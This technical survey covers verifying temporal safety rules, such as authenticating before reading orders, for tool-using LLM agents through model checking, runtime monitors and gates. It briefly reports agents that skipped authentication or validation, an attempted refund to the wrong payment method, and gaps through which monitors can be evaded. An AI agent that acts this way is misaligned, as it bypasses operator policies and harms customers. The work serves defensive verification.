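# Verifying temporal safety properties of tool-using language model agents

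## Tool-using agents, temporal properties and model checking

A tool-using agent is a program in which a large language model chooses each action and ordinary software carries it out. The model requests calls to functions, known as tools, that can look up a customer, read a file, move money or delete a record. Companies already run such agents in customer service, software engineering and healthcare, where many of the agents' actions are hard to reverse.

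An operator who gives an agent tools usually also gives it a policy, a set of rules that its behaviour must obey. Some rules concern a single action, such as a ban on deleting the root directory. Others concern the order of actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, gives the standard example that authentication must come before access to data.

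Requirements about order and time are temporal properties. If an agent violates a temporal safety property, it does so at a definite moment, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. Model checking automatically searches all the behaviours of a system for one that violates such a property. In agent research, the technique developed around programs whose plans a programmer had written into a library beforehand. A language model generates its plan during the run, so it is less clear what to search.

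### The agent loop

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's operation as a short cycle. The software sends the model its context, which is all the text so far: instructions, the user's request, earlier tool calls and their results. The model replies with text. If the reply contains a tool call (the name of a tool and a value for each of its arguments), the software extracts the call and adds it to the context. It then runs the tool, which may change a database, and appends the result to the context. The cycle then repeats. If a reply contains no tool call, the software passes the text to the user and the cycle stops.

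The model does not access the database directly. Every call passes through the software between them, which can check it. Checking a run in advance is difficult because the model chooses each call using results that are not available when the run begins. The full sequence of calls is therefore known only after the run, unless the model is required to write a plan first.

### A shop with two rules

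Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated online shop for testing agents. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent gets fifteen tools and a written policy. Consider a cut-down version with four tools. `find_user` looks up an account from an email address, `get_order` returns the contents of an order, `refund` pays money back and `send_email` writes to the customer. Two rules come from the shop's policy, slightly simplified:

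- The agent must authenticate the customer before it reads any order.
- The agent must have the customer's explicit yes to the refund of an order before it refunds that order.

In one of the benchmark's test cases, a customer named Sofia Li asks to return a digital camera and supplies the order number. Kamath and colleagues ran this case with an agent supervised by DynaGuard, a guardrail in which another language model judges the agent's output against the policy. The agent looked up the order without first calling `find_user`, then told the customer what it had found. The lookup seems normal on its own, because shop agents routinely read orders and the order number was real. However, it would have been proper only after a successful `find_user` call. Without that call, anyone who has seen an order number can access someone else's purchases.

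In another case from Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account although the customer had paid by credit card. A checker can catch that error from the one call if it can look up how the customer paid, whereas for Sofia Li's order it needs the history.

Checking only the outcome of a run can also miss temporal violations. Yao and colleagues score a run by comparing the final database with the intended one and searching the agent's messages for required facts. They point out that an agent can issue a return without the customer's confirmation and still receive a full score.

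### Traces and transition systems

A trace records the order of events. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) represents each step as a tuple of the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the position in the sequence. A trace is the list of these tuples. For the confirmation rule, the shop's traces must also include user messages, because the customer's yes is a message and not a tool call.

A trace records one run. Havelund and Roşu (2002), who built trace checkers for NASA software, note in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* that checking single runs scales well but cannot prove a system correct. A claim about every run needs a description of every run, usually a transition system. Pnueli (1977) defines this in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* as a set of states, a relation that pairs each state with its possible successors, and an initial state. A run starts at the initial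 state and follows the relation. Where a state has several successors, runs branch, so a small transition system can represent a great many of them. Each state also carries labels for the basic facts that hold there. In the shop, these include "`find_user` has just returned an account" (`auth` for short) and "the agent has just called `get_order`".

A recorded run is also a transition system. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling*, turn a run of N events into a chain of N + 2 states, with a start state before the first event and an idle state at the end that leads only to itself. The idle state makes the run infinite, because the standard logic is defined over infinite executions.

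### Temporal operators

Temporal logic adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". Each formula is true or false at a given point of a run. *Always*, *eventually* and *until* describe the run from that point on, while *once* and *since* describe the run up to that point.

| Operator | True at a point when | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| always F | F holds now and at every later point | From now on, the agent makes no refund without a yes |
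| eventually F | F holds now or at some later point | The agent will at some time email the customer |
| F until G | G holds now or later, and F holds at every point before that | The agent reads no order until it has authenticated the customer |
| once F | F holds now or held at some earlier point | The agent has authenticated the customer at some time so far |
| F since G | G holds now or held earlier, and F has held at every point after that | The customer has not withdrawn the request since confirming it |

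With these, the authentication rule becomes

`always (get_order → once auth)`

where the arrow means "if … then". The confirmation rule has the same shape, except that it must be the same order on both sides: for every order o, `always (refund(o) → once confirmed(o))`.

The *until* version in the table does not quite express the authentication rule, because *until* requires its second condition to eventually hold. If a customer asks about the return policy and leaves, the conversation violates the formula because the agent never authenticated anyone, even though it never read an order. The *once* version allows this conversation.

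It also takes little computation and memory to check. Havelund and Roşu observe that a checker can update each backward-looking operator from its value one step earlier. For example, "once F" is true now if F is true now or "once F" was true a step ago. Their algorithm keeps two bits for each subformula. The formula inside *always* in the authentication rule has four subformulas, counting itself, so eight bits are enough however long the run gets.

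### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definitions that the field still uses. If a run violates a safety property, the violation occurs at an identifiable point, and no continuation can undo it. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call the run up to such a point a bad prefix, which is a finite sequence with no extension that satisfies the property. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix.

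The authentication rule is a safety property. A trace that contains `get_order` with no earlier authentication is a bad prefix, and authenticating the customer afterwards does not undo the violation. Cleaning up damage does not undo a violation either. Fu and colleagues describe a compromised script that creates a forbidden directory, which a cleanup step then deletes. The disk looks clean at the end, but the property "this directory never exists" failed when the script ran.

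Unlike a safety property, a liveness property can still be satisfied whatever has happened so far in an unfinished run. For example, if the property is "Every refund is eventually followed by an email to the customer", the next call may send the email, however long the customer has waited. For this reason, Elkoussy and Perez, whose checker can block calls during a run, check such requirements only after the run has ended, when it is clear whether the email was sent.

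Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and one of their examples is *until*. In the shop example, the safety part is "the agent reads no order before authentication" and the liveness part is "authentication eventually happens", which failed when the customer left.

*On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) proves that the properties of the form "always, some condition on the past" are exactly the safety properties, if the condition may be any condition on the history so far. Rules written in this form can therefore express every safety property.

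### Linear and branching time

Each formula above describes a single run, and a system satisfies it if every run does. This is the linear view of time, and its standard language is linear temporal logic (LTL). In the branching view, usually expressed in computation tree logic (CTL), each moment has a tree of possible futures, and a formula can distinguish what happens in all of them from what happens in at least one. "At every point the agent can reach, it can still hand the customer over to a human" is a branching requirement. No single run can refute it, because a run without a handover may still have offered the chance at every step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, 2026) checks plans from a language model against CTL policies with the model checker nuXmv. Fu and colleagues use nuXmv with LTL on recorded runs, where there is only one future and branching formulas would add nothing. The authentication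 rule, that no order is placed before authentication on any path, means the same in both views.

### A model check by hand

Kupferman and Vardi define the model-checking problem for LTL as deciding, given a formula and a transition system, whether all executions of the system satisfy the formula. Suppose the shop agent writes this plan before it acts:

1. Ask the customer for an email address.
2. Call `find_user` with the address. If the customer would rather not give one, skip this step and use the order number from the first message.
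3. Call `get_order`.
4. Ask the customer to confirm the refund of this order, and wait for a yes.
5. Call `refund`.

The transition system has six states, numbered 0 to 5 after the last step completed. The possible moves are 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5, plus the shortcut from 1 to 3. (The idle state at the end makes no difference to this check.)

The rule becomes a three-state automaton, a machine that changes state as events arrive. It starts in N ("not authenticated"). From N, authentication moves it to A ("authenticated"), a `get_order` call moves it to V ("violation"), and any other event leaves it in N. It never leaves A, because the agent may read orders after authentication, and it never leaves V, because a violation cannot be undone. The event sequences that end in V are exactly the bad prefixes of the rule.

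We check the plan by running it alongside the automaton. A pair such as (1, N) means that the agent has completed step 1 and the automaton is in state N. Starting from (0, N), we list every pair that a step of the plan can lead to.

| From | Event | To |
|---|---|---|
| (0, N) | agent asks for an email address | (1, N) |
| (1, N) | `find_user` returns an account | (2, A) |
| (1, N) | `get_order`, after the shortcut | (3, V) |
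| (2, A) | `get_order` | (3, A) |
| (3, A) | customer confirms | (4, A) |
| (4, A) | `refund` | (5, A) |

The third row reaches V, and the path leading there is the counterexample. The agent asks for an email address, the customer declines, and the agent reads the order anyway. State 3 of the plan appears in two pairs, (3, V) and (3, A). The agent has just read the order in both, and only the automaton's state distinguishes the proper history from the improper one.

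This side-by-side construction is the product of the plan and the automaton. It reduces a question about whole histories to a question about reachable pairs, which a plain depth-first search can answer, according to RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Verifying Regular Safety Properties*. *Agentproof* (2026) applies the same product to the workflow graphs of agents. Liveness properties need more work because a violation is an endless run, so the search has to look for bad cycles.

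In practice, size limits what can be checked. Six plan states and three automaton states make at most eighteen pairs, but each further rule or variable multiplies the number. Kupferman and Vardi show that an automaton that recognises every bad prefix of an LTL formula may also be doubly exponential in the formula's length. For natural safety formulas, they show that an automaton can avoid this doubly exponential size if it only has to catch at least one bad prefix of each violating run.

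Nikolaou returns the counterexample to the agent so that it can repair the plan. Here, the policy of Yao and colleagues also allows authentication by name and postcode, so step 2 can fall back on those, which removes the shortcut. A second search finds the pairs (0, N), (1, N), (2, A), (3, A), (4, A) and (5, A). None contains V, so every behaviour of the model satisfies the rule.

The conclusion applies only to behaviour that the model includes, because model checking, as Baier and Katoen (2008) define it in *Principles of Model Checking*, checks whether a model of a system satisfies a property. This model omits, for example, an agent that drops its plan halfway because a tool result contained new instructions. It also gives step 2 only one outcome, a successful lookup, but a real lookup can return "user not found". Kamath and colleagues guard against this by requiring, in their version of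 the rule, that the lookup succeeded and that the account it found owns the order. If a failed lookup is added to the model as a second outcome of step 2, with `get_order` still the next step, the search reaches V again.

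## Model checking when the plans are fixed in advance

In the early 2000s, agents ran on plans that a programmer had written, so it was easy to describe everything an agent might do. Many followed the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design. An agent's beliefs are the facts it has stored about itself and its surroundings, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. All three are data structures in an ordinary program, so a checker can inspect them directly.

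### Choosing a plan from the library

AgentSpeak, which Rao introduced in 1996, is a programming language for BDI agents. A plan in AgentSpeak has a trigger (usually a new goal), a guard, which is a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a list of actions and subgoals. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, give the program of a robot that searches a five-by-five grid for garbage and carries each piece to a second robot at an incinerator. Two of its nine plans, slightly simplified, are:

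```
+!go(P) : at(P) <- true.
+!go(P) : true  <- move_towards(P); !go(P).
```

Both plans respond to the goal of going to a place P. If the robot is already at P, the upper plan applies and there is nothing left to do. The lower plan, whose guard always holds, moves the robot one step and then sets the same goal again.

The interpreter, the program that runs the agent, works in cycles. In each cycle, it updates the beliefs from the sensors and takes the oldest unhandled event, such as a new goal. It then searches the library, in the order the programmer wrote it, for the first plan whose trigger matches the event and whose guard follows from the beliefs. That plan becomes part of an intention, and the interpreter carries out one step of one intention before the next cycle. If no plan fits, the interpreter discards the event. The order of the library therefore matters. If the two plans above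 were swapped, the robot would never finish going anywhere.

Guards are easy to get wrong. In an early version of the program, the plan for dealing with newly found garbage had no guard, so the robot also reacted to garbage it passed while delivering another piece. The model checker found the error because it tried every placement of the garbage, including those with a second piece on the robot's route.

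### Translating the agent for SPIN

SPIN is a model checker for systems of communicating processes described in a language called Promela. *Model Checking AgentSpeak* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2003) introduced AgentSpeak(F), a restricted version of AgentSpeak, and showed how to translate its programs into Promela.

The restrictions keep the number of states finite. The user sets a maximum for the number of beliefs, unhandled events, messages and plans under way at any one time. If a run exceeds the limit on plans, the check stops with an error instead of reporting success. The translator turns each plan's action list into a procedure, and the beliefs and events into lists of bounded length. The user must also write the environment as a Promela process. For the robots, this process places the garbage at random and lets the gripper fail up to twice per piece. SPIN then searches every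 combination of placements, failures and relative speeds of the two robots.

The properties are formulas of linear temporal logic with added terms for beliefs, desires and intentions. The robot believes a fact if the fact is in its list of beliefs, and intends a goal if a plan for that goal is under way or suspended. One of the properties in the study is a safety property:

`always (does(r1, next_slot) → (not at_incinerator(r1) and believes(r1, checking)))`

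In words, whenever the collecting robot `r1` moves on to the next square of its search, it is not at the incinerator and it believes that it is searching.

Five of the six properties held. The sixth required that if the collecting robot believes there is garbage where it stands, there will eventually be garbage at the incinerator. This failed because of a mistake in the property, not in the program. After the collecting robot delivers the last piece, the second robot can burn it before the collecting robot updates its beliefs. The collecting robot then briefly believes there is garbage where it stands, although the piece is gone and no more will ever arrive.

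### Running the interpreter inside the checker

A translation of this kind works for only one language, and the checker verifies the translation instead of the program that will run. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes a different approach, a framework called MCAPL with two parts. The Agent Infrastructure Layer is a Java toolkit for building interpreters for BDI languages. AJPF is an extension of Java PathFinder, a model checker that runs compiled Java programs on a special virtual machine. The virtual machine can return to any point where an execution could have gone differently and try the alternative.

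AJPF therefore runs the agent's actual interpreter, one reasoning cycle at a time, and checks the property after each cycle. Supporting a new language means writing an interpreter, which took about two weeks for the GOAL language. Dennis and colleagues did not prove that their interpreter matches GOAL's published definition, so it could still contain errors.

Both groups checked that at some point the collecting robot intends to resume its search and believes that it is searching. This shared property allows a rare comparison of the computing resources each check needed.

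| Method | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Translation to Promela, checked with SPIN | 333,413 | 66 seconds |
| Translation to Java, checked with Java PathFinder | 236,946 | 18 hours 49 minutes |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

AJPF visits far fewer states, but each transition executes a large amount of Java code. The two Java figures are only roughly comparable, since Java PathFinder changed between the studies. The size of the problem also greatly affects the running time. With the garbage in fixed positions, SPIN needed 5 seconds and Java PathFinder needed 77.

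Later work tried to combine a faithful model with a fast checker. In *Model Checking of vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet (2024) translate programs in an extension of GOAL into input for the model checkers NuSMV and Storm, and prove that the generated model is equivalent to the program. They tested the translation on a logistics system with three mobile robots, and describe most earlier case studies as relatively simple.

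### What a language model changes

Suppose a programmer had written the shop agent in AgentSpeak:

```
+!show(O) : auth <- get_order(O); tell_customer(O).
+!show(O) : true <- find_user; !show(O).
```

Only one plan calls `get_order`, and its guard is `auth`, so the authentication rule holds whatever the customer says, provided the agent acquires the belief `auth` only from a successful lookup. This argument depends on four assumptions, each of which is less likely to hold when a language model writes the plan.

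The agent cannot add plans to its library during a run, so no other plan can call `get_order`. A language model may write a new plan for every request, which leaves no library to verify before deployment. A checker can verify each new plan before the agent acts, but it then has to be fast, since a customer might wait a minute for an answer but not nine hours. A checker that runs before deployment has to allow for every plan the model could write.

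Plans also have a defined meaning. The language's rules determine when a guard holds and which plan the interpreter selects, and the interpreter must follow them. No such rules apply when a language model writes "Verify the customer if necessary, then look up the order" as its plan. The sentence doesn't specify when verification is necessary, and the model may later do something else. If the model instead writes its plan as a program and an interpreter runs it, the plan has a precise meaning again.

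Beliefs in the AgentSpeak version are also finite and open to inspection, because `auth` is either in the list of beliefs or not. A language model's context is free text, with no entry that shows whether the model treats the customer as authenticated, so the checker has to use facts that the surrounding software records, such as a successful return from `find_user`. Properties of beliefs and intentions then become properties of calls and results. This loses part of what Dennis and colleagues wanted to verify, which was why an agent chose an action as well as what it did.

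The environment model is the part of this method that carries over best to language model agents. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) checked a rescue robot without simulating the disaster area. Whenever the robot consulted its sensors, the model checker, AJPF, explored both possible results, "human seen" and "no human seen". It verified that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. This result covers only the robot's decisions. To prove that the robot actually finds the human, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the human stays in one place, and the proof fails without the last assumption.

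The same technique works for tools, because the checker can let `find_user` return an account or an error and explore both cases. However, a sensor reading affects a BDI agent only through the plans and guards that the programmer wrote, whereas the text that a tool returns to a language model may contain instructions and could lead to any call.

### Workflow graphs

Many developers still fix part of the plan. In frameworks such as LangGraph, they define a workflow graph whose nodes are steps (a model call, a tool call or a human approval) and whose edges are the permitted transitions. The model writes text inside the nodes and may choose between edges, but it cannot add edges, so the agent again has something close to a closed plan library.

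*Agentproof* extracts such graphs automatically, which saves the developer from describing the agent again in a language like Promela. It supports four frameworks:

- In LangGraph, developers declare nodes and edges explicitly, so the extractor can read them off.
- CrewAI stores a list of tasks and a setting for whether they run in sequence or under a manager, from which the extractor works out the edges.
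- AutoGen organises agents as a group conversation, and the edges follow from who may speak after whom. Agents that take turns produce a loop.
- Google's Agent Development Kit nests agents inside sequential, parallel and looping containers, which the extractor flattens into one graph.

The tool then runs six structural checks, including checks for dead ends and unreachable exits. It also compiles each temporal rule into a finite automaton and searches the pairs of graph node and automaton state, as in the shop example.

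*Agentproof*'s rule language has seven forms and no operators for the past, which makes some ordering rules hard to express. Its "deploy approval" rule is `deploy -> F approve`, where `F` stands for "eventually". In the automaton for this form, a deployment leads to a waiting state, an approval leads back, and a second deployment while waiting is a violation. An agent can therefore deploy once without violating the rule, even if approval comes only afterwards or never. The authentication rule, "no `get_order` until authentication", has no direct translation either, because *Agentproof*'s *until* accepts only the names of events.

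One of the structural checks avoids this problem for human approval. It deletes all human nodes from the graph and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable. If so, some path leads to the tool without approval. The same test would work for authentication if it deleted the `find_user` node instead, although it would not detect a failed lookup.

*Agentproof* tests its tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, which the tool's developers wrote themselves and which deliberately include common mistakes. Five had structural defects. In an email assistant, the step that drafts replies to normal-priority messages had no connection to the step that sends them. Ten had no human approval step, though some of these were low-risk workflows that arguably did not need one. The paper also defines 15 temporal rules and compares the search with 180 random runs. For the forbidden-tool and "eventually"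 rules, the search found every violation that the random runs found, plus a missing review of an email draft on a path the runs had not taken. These results show that the tool finds the kinds of mistake it was built for, but they do not measure how common such mistakes are in real systems.

Speed is unlikely to be a problem. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on synthetic graphs with 5,000 nodes. *Agentproof* gives no timing for the temporal search at that size, and its largest search on the 18 workflows covered only 24 pairs. But a rule with three automaton states gives at most 15,000 pairs on a 5,000-node graph, far fewer than SPIN searched in the two-robot case.

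The graph is small because it leaves out almost everything except the order of steps. *Agentproof* treats every path as possible, including those that edge conditions rule out, so it can report violations that would never occur. It can also miss real violations if the extracted graph is wrong. In LangGraph, it identifies human approval by the word "human" in a node's name, so it classifies a review step with another name as a model call and could classify a model call named `humanize_reply` as a review.

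### Contracts for model steps

*Agentproof* does not describe what a model step achieves. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds this description through contracts, which state what must hold before a step and what should hold after it. A language model writes the contracts from the step's instructions, and Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, verifies that the earlier steps establish what each step needs. Before one workflow for fixing software ran, the check found that the step `verify_fix` would not receive the evidence it needed from the previous step, because each step started with an empty conversation.

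Lean cannot prove that a language model follows a step's instruction, so Wang and colleagues assume it. Their assumption, *LLMExec*, is that if a step starts in a context that satisfies its precondition, the model can produce a context that satisfies its postcondition. The formula requires only that such a result exists and does not exclude others. A successful check therefore shows that the workflow can succeed if each step does, whereas a safety property requires that no possible result leads to a violation. In the shop, a step with the instruction "authenticate the customer" would have the postcondition `auth`, and the step that reads the order would pass the check, but a run in which the model skips the lookup would still break the rule. To catch such cases, *Lean4Agent* also checks recorded runs against the contracts, partly with a language model as judge.

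Wang and colleagues measured task success rather than safety. They had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 40 workflows and, for each of two benchmarks, picked three that passed the check and three that failed. Averaged over five models, the passing workflows solved 58% of 50 hard software problems and the failing ones 43%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 37% and 28%. Passing the contract check thus seems to indicate a better-designed workflow, although three workflows per group is a small sample.

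The contracts were mostly accurate. A manual review found errors in 36 of 1,460 conditions, and correcting them changed no verdict. However, 34 of the 36 conditions were too permissive, which can let a faulty workflow pass.

### A model that may call any tool

Many agents have no fixed workflow or contracts. They run the simple loop described earlier, in which the model can call any tool at every turn. The graph of this loop has a central node for the model, with edges to and from each tool.

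Checking the authentication rule on this graph takes one step. The search starts at the model's node with the automaton in state N ("not authenticated"). One edge from that node leads to `get_order`, which moves the automaton to V ("violation"). The counterexample is a run in which the agent reads an order as its first action.

Nearly every other ordering rule fails in the same way. Since the model may choose any tool at any time, every finite sequence of calls is a path through the graph. A rule that a must come before b fails on the sequence containing only b. More generally, a safety property fails if any possible sequence of calls is a bad prefix, and a property with no such sequence forbids nothing. The exceptions are rules that the tools themselves enforce, for example if `get_order` returns an error unless the customer has logged in.

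This result is the same for a careful model and a reckless one, so we learn nothing about the agent from it. Instructing the model to authenticate first may make the violation rare, but it doesn't change the result because the edge to `get_order` is still there.

The result changes if the software between the model and the tools contains a gate and the transition system includes it. Suppose the gate stores one bit, `auth`, which starts as false, and blocks calls to `get_order` while `auth` is false.

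| `auth` before | The model requests | What happens | `auth` after |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | `find_user` | the tool returns an account | true |
| false | `find_user` | the tool returns an error | false |
| false | `get_order` | the gate refuses the call | false |
| false | any other tool | the tool runs | false |
| true | any tool | the tool runs | true |

The automaton is in state N while `auth` is false and in state A ("authenticated") once it is true. No row leads to V, so the rule holds for every sequence of requests any model could make. This swaps the roles in the method of Dennis and colleagues, who let the sensors report anything and verified the agent's decisions. Here the agent may request anything, and the checker verifies the gate. The proof needs no assumption about the language model, but every call must pass through the gate, and the real gate must behave like the one in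 the table.

A workflow graph can do the same if the framework makes `get_order` available only in a node that comes after a successful lookup. The extracted graph then has to show which tools the model can choose between. *Agentproof* formally defines a node as one event that carries the names of all its tools. A node that offers both `draft_email` and `human_review` would therefore appear to call both at once, even if the model only ever calls `draft_email`. Giving each tool its own node avoids this.

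The gate does not make the agent authenticate anyone. A model can keep requesting `get_order` forever, receive a refusal each time, and satisfy the rule without ever helping the customer.

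## Safety properties that can be stated over tool calls

The gate that refuses `get_order` before authentication needs no information about the model's plans. Its rule depends only on a successful lookup and a request to read an order, and the software between the model and the tools records both. An operator can write many other rules in the same way about events that this software records.

### What a rule can mention

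A rule can refer only to tool names, arguments, results, user messages and times. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) turns these into a fixed list of tests. One is true when the agent calls a given tool. Others compare an argument or a result with a pattern, compare a field with a value stored earlier, or count how often the agent has called a tool. Ordinary code evaluates each test, so the same trace always gives the same answer.

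A single call can produce several events. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the documentation for a commercial system that checks agents' calls, distinguishes a request, a response (the tool returned successfully) and an error (the system denied the call or the tool failed). A rule must refer to the right event. For example, "No `get_order` without an earlier `find_user` request" allows the agent to read an order after a failed lookup. Changing "request" to "response" means the lookup must have succeeded.

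Safety properties stated over tool calls cannot refer to the agent's beliefs, goals or intentions. Suppose the shop wants the agent to make a refund only if the agent believes the item is faulty. No event corresponds to that belief. The developer could add a `reason` argument to `refund` and require the value "faulty", but this constrains only what the model writes, and the model can write "faulty" about a working camera. A rule that requires a report from the returns department is easier to check and probably closer to what the shop wants.

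Rules that depend on the meaning of text are also hard to check. The confirmation rule requires a yes from the customer, but a pattern that matches "yes" would also accept "Yes, but I'm keeping the camera". *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) puts rules about the meaning of free text in a separate class that structural monitoring cannot decide.

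Xiao and colleagues tested their rules on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records. The rules flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the flags were correct. They attribute the misses to dangers in the meaning of the text rather than in the procedure. These figures may overstate how well the rules work, since the rules came from the benchmark's list of risk types.

Xiao and colleagues found 37 policy rules in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, that can be checked using only the names, arguments and order of tool calls. They left out rules that need facts from the database. When only the final database was checked, Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, completed between 25% and 60% of the tasks on all four attempts, depending on the domain. When every attempt also had to obey the 37 rules, the figure fell to 0% in all three domains.

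### A catalogue of rules

In the examples below, `confirmed(7)` is the customer's confirmation of the refund for order 7, and `refund(7)` is the agent's request to make that refund. Each rule applies to every order o. The traces omit events that are irrelevant to the rule.

The simplest pattern is precedence, where one event must come before another.

```
rule       always (refund(o) → once confirmed(o))
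satisfied  confirmed(7), refund(7)
violated   refund(7), confirmed(7)
```

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the precedence form for rules that accompany agent skills, which are third-party packages of instructions and tools. One example requires an agent to validate its output files before handing them over. Precedence rules also combine into longer procedures. If b requires an earlier a, and c requires an earlier b, the agent can do c only after doing a and then b.

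In a prohibition after an event, the earlier event removes a permission rather than granting one. Here `email_outside` is a `send_email` call to anyone other than the customer.

```
rule       always (email_outside → not once get_order)
satisfied  email_outside, get_order
violated   get_order, email_outside
```

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider uses almost the same rule, "no Send after FileRead", and warns that its effectiveness depends on how sending is defined. The definition has to include every way to send a message, and there may be many, some of them hard to find. In the shop, a tool that posts notes to a shared support ticket might be one. The rule also forbids an outside email after the order has been read, even if the email contains nothing from the order. A single run cannot show whether information actually flowed from the order to the email.

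Sometimes an earlier event satisfies a requirement only if nothing has invalidated it since. Suppose the shop adds a tool that changes the items in an order, and `changed(o)` records that the tool succeeded on order `o`.

```
rule       always (refund(o) → (not changed(o) since confirmed(o)))
satisfied  confirmed(7), changed(7), confirmed(7), refund(7)
violated   confirmed(7), changed(7), refund(7)
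```

The precedence rule would accept the violating trace because the customer had already confirmed once. With *since*, the change invalidates that confirmation, so the agent has to ask again.

The same pattern limits an approval to one use if a completed refund takes the place of the change. AWS gives such a rule for bank transfers. It checks for earlier transfer *responses*, because a rule that checked for requests would also match the current request, and every transfer would block itself. However, AWS notes that the system records a response shortly after the call completes. If an agent sends two transfers back to back, the check on the second could run before the first response is recorded, and both could pass on one approval. A rule that checked for earlier requests but not the current one would close this gap, but then a failed transfer would use up the approval.

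Other rules match data across calls. In the next example, `order_result(o, m)` means that `get_order` returned order o with payment method m.

```
rule       always (refund(o, m) → once order_result(o, m))
satisfied  order_result(7, card), refund(7, card)
violated   order_result(7, card), refund(7, PayPal)
```

This rule catches the PayPal refund that Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted, and the checker needs no access to the shop's database. AWS uses the pattern to stop an agent from sending money to an account number it made up, by requiring the destination to be an account that an earlier lookup returned.

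Li and colleagues found a violation of a rule that requires an agent to validate a file before using it. In a recorded run of a driving task, the agent estimated the camera's motion from a video and used the estimate to pick out moving objects without validating it first. It validated only the final output, which passed every format check. The rule needs a variable for the file, because otherwise an earlier validation of any other file would satisfy it.

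A time window limits how long an earlier event counts.

```
rule       always (refund(o) → once[10 min] confirmed(o))
satisfied  confirmed(7) at 12:00, refund(7) at 12:08
violated   confirmed(7) at 12:00, refund(7) at 12:15
```

Time windows can also impose a pause, such as no new transfer within a minute of the last completed one. They need care in longer procedures because the delays allowed between steps add up. AWS uses two rules to chain a balance lookup, a transaction history call and a transfer. The history call must follow the lookup within five minutes, and the transfer must follow the history call within five minutes, so the balance may be almost ten minutes old when the money moves.

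Finally, a rule can limit a count or a running total.

```
rule       always (refund → refunds so far, including this one, total at most $500)
satisfied  refund($200), refund($250)
violated   refund($200), refund($250), refund($100)
```

Each refund in the violating trace is smaller than the limit, so a check on individual amounts would miss the violation. AWS supports both counts and sums but warns that they cover only one session, so a caller who controls the session identifier can reset them by starting a new session. AWS also counts events rather than people, so two approvals may come from the same manager.

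### Variables, clocks and sums

Plain linear temporal logic is propositional, meaning a formula uses a fixed, finite list of facts, each true or false at every step. Some of the shop's rules can be written this way, but others need a more expressive logic.

| Rule | What it needs beyond propositional logic |
|---|---|
| Authentication before any order | nothing |
| No outside email after reading an order | nothing |
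| Confirmed, and unchanged since | a variable for the order |
| Refund to the original payment method | variables for the order and the method |
| Confirmed within the last ten minutes | a variable for the order, and a clock |
| Refunds of at most $500 per session | a running total |

A counting argument shows why variables are needed. Suppose order numbers have no upper limit and a formula uses k facts, each of which depends only on the current event. Every event then reduces to one of at most 2^k combinations of true and false. Because there are infinitely many orders, two of them, say 7 and 8, must produce the same combination when the customer confirms them and the same combination when the agent refunds them. The traces `confirmed(7), refund(7)` and `confirmed(7), refund(8)` then reduce to the same sequence, so the formula is either true of both or false of both, although only the second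 breaks the rule.

If the shop had only a hundred orders, we could write the rule out once for each order. First-order temporal logic covers any number of orders with the phrase "for every order o". A monitor can still check such a formula, because an order that the agent never tries to refund cannot violate the rule. However, the monitor has to store the set of confirmed orders, which grows as the run continues.

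Xiao and colleagues keep their formulas propositional by letting facts depend on earlier events as well as the current one. Their software stores values from earlier events, compares them with the current call, and passes only the resulting true or false to a finite automaton. This moves the growing memory out of the formula and into the software, which must still be set up to store the right values. If the software stores only the latest confirmed order, the trace `confirmed(7), confirmed(8), refund(7)` fails the comparison although the customer agreed to both refunds.

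*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, attaches a time to each event and an interval to each temporal operator, which gives a metric temporal logic. It also shows that if time advances in whole units, the intervals can be replaced by making each clock tick an event in the trace and counting the ticks with an ordinary formula. A ten-minute window measured in seconds then needs about 600 nested steps. Unlike variables, metric operators add no expressive power in this setting, but they make formulas far shorter.

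Kekatos and colleagues use metric first-order temporal logic to express rules such as "the user consented to this action within the last 24 hours", which require both variables and time windows. They check these rules with an existing monitor called MonPoly.

Finite automata can enforce some limits on counts and totals, but not all. Enforcing "at most three refunds" takes five states, one for each count from zero to three and one for the violation. A $500 limit on total refunds, counted in whole dollars, takes 502. Built-in sums let us state such a limit without writing out the states. But a finite automaton cannot enforce "never refund more in this session than the customer has paid in it", because the difference between the two totals has no upper limit. Schneider gives a similar example and adds that the policies of real systems seem to need only modest amounts of storage.

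Some rules require a monitor with unbounded memory. Basin and colleagues describe a system that, after a failure, must undo its actions in reverse order before it continues. A monitor for this rule needs a stack of the actions still to undo. The stack can grow without limit, so no finite automaton can monitor the rule. An operator who wants an agent to roll back a half-finished job would need a rule like this.

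### Why these rules are safety properties

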